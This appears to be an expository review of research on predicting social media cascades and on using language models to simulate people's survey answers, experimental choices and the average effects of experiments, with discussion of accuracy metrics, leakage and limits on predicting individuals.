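Suppose a certain kind of post has a 5 per cent chance of getting 60 shares and otherwise gets none. The average is three shares, so a model that minimises squared error predicts three for every such post and is wrong each time. But the average across 10,000 of these posts will almost always be between 2.7 and 3.3, because the errors largely cancel out. If the model predicts six shares for another kind of post, and those posts average six, the predicted and actual averages will match closely in both groups.

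This works because the cascades are separate, even though people within each cascade influence one another. An advertiser can therefore plan with some confidence when paying for thousands of small posts, but not when basing a whole campaign on a single video.

Martin and colleagues take the good match between averages as a sign that some of the remaining error is due to chance, but that error could equally come from missing information. A model that predicts the overall average for every post also gets the average right, no matter how much better a model with more information could do.

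### Predicting after the first shares

Once a post has begun to spread, a forecaster can use its early success as a clue. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) followed for 28 days photos that people and organisations had posted publicly on Facebook in June 2013.

Most cascades stay small, so a model could be right nearly every time by predicting that none would grow. To avoid this, Cheng and colleagues asked whether a photo reshared k times would reach the median final size of all photos reshared at least k times. Half of them do, so a random guess is right 50 per cent of the time. The median was about 2k, so they were in effect asking whether the cascade would double.

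After five reshares, their model was right 79.5 per cent of the time. The table shows its accuracy with each kind of information alone.

| Information from the first five reshares | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% |
| Speed and timing | 78.0% |
| The people who reshared the photo | 73.0% |
| The pattern of connections between them | 67.1% |
| The original poster | 63.7% |
| The photo and its caption | 55.8% |

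Accuracy rose as the cascade grew. It was easier to predict whether a photo with 25 reshares would get another 25 than whether one with five would get another five. Having seen more of the cascade does not fully explain this, since the forecaster also had to predict further ahead.

One reason is that early measurements become less noisy as reshares accumulate. If reshares arrive randomly at a steady rate, an estimate of that rate is typically wrong by about 45 per cent when based on five reshares and 10 per cent when based on 100. Cheng and colleagues found that averages over the resharers, such as their average number of friends, also became better predictors as the number of resharers grew. Luck probably matters less too, because further growth no longer depends on whether one or two well-connected people happen to see the photo.

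The first few reshares were nevertheless less useful for predicting which photos would be reshared most among those that reached at least 1,000 reshares than among those that reached at least 100. For a fixed group of photos, predictions became steadily more accurate with each additional reshare observed.

The accuracy of 79.5 per cent is consistent with the low R² for tweets. Cheng and colleagues left out photos with fewer than five reshares, so their model did not predict which posts would spread at all. They also predicted only whether a cascade would double, while Martin and colleagues predicted the exact size of each cascade. Even then, accuracy was slightly below 70 per cent for photos from ordinary users, compared with more than 80 per cent for those from the pages of companies, celebrities and other public figures.

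Cheng and colleagues also studied identical photos uploaded by different people. As with Music Lab's repeated releases, copies of the same content differed widely in popularity, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.79. But given the first reshares of ten copies, a model could pick the most popular one about half the time, compared with 10 per cent for a random guess. The speed of resharing was again the best predictor.

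Unlike the songs in Music Lab, the copies started on unequal terms. Some came from pages with huge followings and others from people with a few hundred friends, and early uploads tended to do better than late ones. Some of the inequality in their success therefore reflects differences a forecaster could have known in advance. The two studies are still compatible, because an item's popularity can be unpredictable at its release but predictable an hour later, once it has had some early luck.

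Other sites show the same pattern. According to Xu, Bi and colleagues, Benjamin Shulman and others compared several kinds of early clue to popularity on Last.fm (music), Flickr (photos), Goodreads (books) and Twitter. They found that the speed of early spread accounted for almost all of the predictability, which dropped quickly without information about timing.

### Recent models

Language models and other neural networks can now extract much more from a post than its topic. In *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025) tested whether this helps predict which memes go viral. They followed 46,578 memes on the discussion site Reddit in spring 2025, and tested their models on memes posted after those used for training. About 5 per cent went viral.

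The researchers used Gemini, Google's language model, to label features such as facial expressions, humour and intended audience. They also trained older neural networks directly on the images and text. Their main score, PR AUC, is roughly the average share of correct picks moving down a model's ranking of memes. A random ranking would score about 0.05 and a perfect one 1.

| Information used | PR AUC |
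|---|---|
| Content only | 0.13 |
| All information after 30 minutes | 0.43 |
| All information after 1 hour | 0.54 |
| All information after 2 hours | 0.65 |
| All information after 7 hours | 0.80 |

Dogan and colleagues' best score for predicting a meme's success from its content was the same with Gemini's labels as with a network trained on the text. They call this score a "Content Ceiling", but a current model trained for the task might do better, because they used Gemini only to label the memes, and the other networks they tried date from 2021 or earlier.

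The advantage of early observation may also be slightly exaggerated. Dogan and colleagues defined a viral meme partly by how fast its popularity grew at its peak, as well as by its final votes and comments. A meme that spread quickly at first was therefore more likely to count as viral.

Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals*, predicted which of 788,873 Reddit posts from 2021 to 2023 would go viral, without using any early votes or comments. They counted a post as viral if it was in the top tenth of its community and had a score of at least 100. A neural network that used the text, the time of posting and the community had a PR AUC of 0.343, compared with about 0.10 for a random ranking. This cannot be compared directly with the 0.13 for memes, because viral posts were twice as common in this study and the network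 was given each post's community.

The researchers then added the year of posting and the topics whose Wikipedia pages had suddenly become popular in the previous week. A post about an earthquake, for example, might do better when many people are reading about earthquakes. These additions raised the score to 0.358, but the year alone accounted for most of the gain. The full model found 53 per cent of the viral posts, and 32 per cent of the posts it picked went viral.

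Even this may overstate how well the model would predict future posts. Somvanshi and colleagues divided the posts at random, so the model learned from posts published in the same weeks as those in the test. On the other hand, they left out each author's past success, which was by far the best predictor on Twitter.

Somvanshi and colleagues also cite a test by El-amrany and others in which language models without special training were worse at predicting success on Reddit than models trained for the task. None of these studies shows that language models have made advance prediction much more accurate. A better judge of content could still help, but the Music Lab results suggest a limit to how much, because a measure of appeal drawn from about 1,400 real listeners reduced the error by only 16 to 38 per cent.

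Data on who influences whom may be more useful. Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna analysed 300 million plays by 2.7 million users of Last.fm. They mapped which users were friends and whose listening others tended to follow. Adding this information raised the precision of their hit song predictions from 14 to 21 per cent.

Cascades can be much more predictable if researchers can measure how each member of a network responds to the others. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated social networks in which every user is a language model. Each agent sees how many of its contacts have shared a post, then shares or ignores it. The researchers measured how a single agent responded in different situations and used this to predict whether a post would spread through the network and how many initial sharers it needed to do so.

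The agents' responses did not depend only on the proportion of their contacts who had shared the post. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it, while one that saw 20 of 100 contacts share it was much more likely to do the same. The response also varied with the post's content, so a forecaster would have to measure it again for each new post. For people, a forecaster would also have to measure more than one person, because people can respond differently to the same post with the same number of shares.

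## Language models that predict people's answers and choices

Researchers use language models to predict what people will say in a survey or do in an experiment. One way is to give a model an interview with a person, or that person's answers to earlier questions, and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. Another is to train a model further on records of choices in experiments to predict a participant's next choice. A third is to describe an experiment to a model and ask only for the average result, a population-level prediction. The best models now predict these averages fairly well, but they are much less reliable at predicting how people differ from one another.

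### Simulating people from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours on their lives and views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. For each person, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript, the person's other survey answers or both, and asked it to answer as that person.

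The original version of the study used OpenAI's GPT-4o and reported an accuracy of 85 per cent, relative to how often people repeated their own answers. A November 2026 revision uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The adjusted accuracy in the table is the raw accuracy divided by 79.5 per cent, the share of survey answers that people repeated after two weeks.

| Information used | Raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy |
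|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60% | 76% |
| Other survey answers | 69% | 87% |
| Interview | 69% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 73% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

An adjusted accuracy of 87 per cent is only 12 points higher than the score from giving everyone the most common answer, which is 75 per cent. Adding demographic facts such as age, race and party barely improved on that baseline. Using the interviews closed about half of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency, and using both interviews and survey answers closed two-thirds.

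Some of this improvement comes from facts that people had already mentioned. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and clues to the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who says they are a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Using such clues is legitimate, but it is easier than predicting an opinion that the person has never hinted at.

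Decision trees, a much simpler method, can also use the survey answers. After learning from other participants' answers to the same questions, they were right 72.6 per cent of the time, about as often as Claude with all its information. Claude had the harder task because it saw no other participants' answers. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that the researchers trained on other participants' interviews and answers, was right 75.2 per cent of the time. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops simulations of this kind.

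### People's own consistency as a ceiling

Dividing a model's accuracy by people's consistency treats that consistency as the highest accuracy a model could reach, but the true ceiling can be higher. Suppose someone chooses between two answers and picks their preferred one 90 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion. Their answers on two occasions agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a model that always predicts their preferred answer is right 90 per cent of the time. If everyone were equally consistent and every question had two options, 79.5 per cent agreement would imply a ceiling of about 88 per cent.

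Memory can make people's answers consistent even when they are unpredictable. Someone who picks an answer at random and repeats it from memory two weeks later is perfectly consistent, but nobody could have predicted the first answer better than chance.

The benchmark also depends on the time between the two surveys. Park and colleagues found that answers to 108 of 131 questions were more consistent over two weeks than earlier research had found over two years. A model that predicts people's answers almost as well as they repeat them after two weeks may therefore predict poorly what they will say in two years.

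### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

Researchers often call a model that imitates a particular person a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), by Olivier Toubia and colleagues, presents a public dataset for building digital twins, containing the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. In the first tests, the twins' accuracy was 72 per cent, or 88 per cent after adjusting for how consistent people's own answers were.

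Those tests mostly used well-known experiments, which might have been in the models' training data, and did not compare the twins with simulations that used only demographics. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore ran 19 new studies with people from the dataset, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation. They used GPT-4.1 to simulate the twins and compared the twins' answers with people's own on 164 outcomes.

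Accuracy in this study is 1 minus the average error, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. Predicting 6 when someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 therefore scores 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins' predictions matched differences between people on the same question.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.63 | 0.00 |
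| None | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| All answers to more than 500 questions | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of answers about a person thus made the predictions no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, though they improved the correlation. This can happen because a model can rank people correctly and still be wrong about each of them. If Anna answers 3 and Ben answers 5, predicting 4 for both is off by one point each. Predicting 4 for Anna and 6 for Ben is also off by one point each, but puts them in the right order. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation between people. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better, and the highest correlation in any version was 0.23.

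Park and colleagues' results look much better partly because they predicted survey answers from similar questions in the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues predicted answers on new topics. The studies also calculate correlation differently. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated it across questions for each person. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model can match that pattern without knowing anything about the individual. This probably explains why Park and colleagues' simulations based on demographics had a correlation of 0.73 on personality, even though their average error was no smaller than if they had predicted the sample average for everyone. Using interviews and survey answers reduced the error from 0.65 to 0.47 points on a five-point scale.

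The newer study also provides some evidence that detailed information about a person can make a simulation more specific to that person. Simulations based on demographics matched the person 61 per cent of the time and a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time. With interviews and survey answers, they matched the person 73 per cent of the time and the generic simulation 64 per cent.

A simple text classifier can predict people's reactions more accurately than a language model asked to simulate them. Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, asked 1,511 Serbians how they would react to 56 social media posts, and had 27 language models predict the answers from descriptions of the participants. For likes and dislikes, the language models' predictions had a Matthews correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.36 for a conventional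 text classifier. The comparison favours the classifier, because it was trained on examples of people's reactions and the language models were not. Still, much of the language models' accuracy probably came from information about the posts rather than about the people reading them.

### Too little variation

Simulated people usually differ from one another less than real people do. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers varied less on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' survey, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70 per cent of the real one when the model had only demographics, and 87 per cent when it had interviews and survey answers. Pew Research Center, which conducts opinion polls, likewise warns that AI estimates understate disagreement and stereotype groups.

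For predicting individuals, however, low variation is not necessarily a fault, because the predictions with the smallest squared errors stay close to the average when there is little relevant information. If the correlation between these predictions and people's answers is 0.2, the standard deviation of the predictions should be a fifth of that of the answers. Researchers who want an artificial sample that resembles a real population need it to vary as much as the real answers do, but adding the missing variation at random would make the individual predictions worse.

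### Centaur: training on choices in experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model to predict people's choices instead of asking it to imitate someone. They built the model, Centaur, by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments rewritten as text. The experiments contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, such as which of two slot machines to play next.

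Centaur gives each option a probability before the participant chooses. The researchers scored it by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the option the person then chose. The table converts these scores back into typical probabilities, so higher is better. Psychologists designed the specialised models for particular kinds of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without further training | Specialised model |
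|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. But it is also given the person's earlier choices in the same experiment, so it is predicting over a very short horizon from early observations of that person. No individual in Psych-101 appears in more than one experiment, so these tests cannot show whether Centaur could use someone's behaviour in one task to predict their behaviour in another.

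Predicting the next choice is also easier than simulating a whole session, because the person's real choices correct the model after each prediction. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur continue from its own choices in one gambling task, it earned about as much as people did. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that, in three tasks, Centaur predicted people well but generated behaviour that differed systematically from theirs. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), however, says that data from recent versions of Centaur are often hard to distinguish from human data.

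Other critics dispute what Centaur's accuracy means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people choose. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same output by quite different processes. These are good objections to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they don't challenge the accuracy of its predictions.

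Centaur may rely on shortcuts, such as predicting that people will repeat their earlier choices. Xie and Zhu, and separately Liu and Ding, reported that it kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the earlier choices, but each pair tested just four experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) examined 27 experiments with smaller models they had trained on Psych-101. Removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage over chance by only 16 per cent. But when the researchers replaced the details of what participants saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than chance.

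The models therefore use the content of the task. The test does not show how well earlier choices alone could predict the next one, because a model trained only on those choices might do better than one tested without most of the information it was trained on.

Oh and Gobet also found that models with fewer than a billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, at predicting the behaviour of new people in familiar experiments. They suggest that such models are close to the limit of predictability in those experiments and could be used to estimate it. But they acknowledge that the models might share a weakness, because all of them were trained on the same data in the same way. In 18 unfamiliar experiments, larger models were clearly better, and only 3 of the 14 models trained this way beat the best model that was not.

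Training a model to be a helpful assistant may make it worse at predicting people's behaviour, according to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which introduces a collection of experiments with 208,021 participants.

### Forecasting the average result of an experiment

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, 2024). They had the model simulate the answers of people shown different messages or questions, and used the differences between the groups' average answers as predictions. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual results, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

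Predicted effects can correlate highly with the true effects and still be the wrong size. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is three times too large. A later version of the study found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. In five experiments by Park and colleagues, simulations based on interviews and survey answers typically overestimated effects by a factor of 4.9, partly because the researchers measured effects in standard deviations, which makes an effect look larger when the simulated people vary too little.

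A model may also have read the published results during training, a problem known as leakage. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported an accuracy of 78 per cent on 276 experiments, but these came from well-known economics research, which training data are likely to contain. Peng and colleagues found signs of leakage in their twins, which strongly tended to accept default options in a classic experiment but not in a new one. The later version of Hewitt and colleagues' study is somewhat reassuring, because the correlations remained high for experiments whose results were not public when GPT-4's training data ended.

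The strongest test so far is Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). It uses the plans that economists register before an experiment, and scores forecasts against results that first became public after the models' training data ended. The models had no internet access, and when Vivalt prompted them for any results they had memorised, they gave none for the papers in the test.

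The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Half of the forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. The mean squared errors, with each paper weighted equally, measure how much the model improved on simple baselines.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | After removing random error in the results |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
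| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 39 per cent lower than that of the better baseline, and 55 per cent lower for the results whose random error Vivalt could estimate and remove. On average, the forecasts were only slightly too large. Wider forecast ranges went with larger errors, so the width of a range partly indicated how hard an effect was to predict. The test covered only 21 papers, and a few of them account for much of the error, but it is good evidence that language models can predict the average effects of new experiments without having seen the results.

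### Why averages are easier than individuals

Random assignment makes the average effect of an experiment easier to predict than any one person's answer. People differ in income, temperament and opinions, but in a large experiment both groups have about the same mix of people, so these differences cancel out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. A forecaster can therefore predict the effect without knowing anything about the individuals.

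Suppose a message raises people's support for a policy by 0.2 standard deviations, and half of the participants see it. If a model predicts only this difference between the groups, its predictions have a variance of 0.2² / 4 = 0.01 across people, compared with a variance of 1 in the answers within each group. Its R² for individual answers is therefore only about 0.01, even though it predicts the average effect exactly.

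*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) likewise cautions that a model can reproduce the pattern of a group's answers without matching the individuals in it. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) therefore tests group and individual matches separately. How far digital twins can make up for missing participants depends on how much each twin's answer reveals about the corresponding person, not just on whether the average effects match.

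Even averages can be hard to predict when one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* cites research by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects in a set of 154 psychology experiments, but only 47 per cent of these interactions.

Opinion polls measure a level instead of a difference, so they lack the advantage of random assignment. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, about as large an error as from asking only eight to ten people. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that simulated voters came within about two percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but were up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, the polling firm that published the test, has an interest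 in the result, but the pattern is what one would expect if the models rely on polls in their training data.

### From answers to conduct

Predicting a survey answer is different from predicting what someone will do later. Park and colleagues collected participants' interviews and survey answers in the same round of the study, so almost no time passed between the interviews and the answers being predicted. Bojić and colleagues asked people how they would react to posts but did not observe what they did on a real site. Many of the outcomes in Peng and colleagues' studies are also attitudes or intentions, such as willingness to share an article.

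The economic games are a better test of conduct, because participants' choices affected how much money they received. The interviews did not improve predictions of these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so the predictions had some room for improvement. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

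A person's real answers can still help predict what they do, as questions about plans to have children did in the Dutch birth contest. But a simulated answer introduces a second source of error. If a twin's answers correlate at 0.2 with the person's, and the person's answers correlate at 0.5 with their later behaviour, the twin's answers may correlate at only 0.1 with that behaviour, which would account for 1 per cent of the variation. Records of what people have done may be a better starting point. Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model accurately predicted someone's later behaviour from a log of their everyday computer use.
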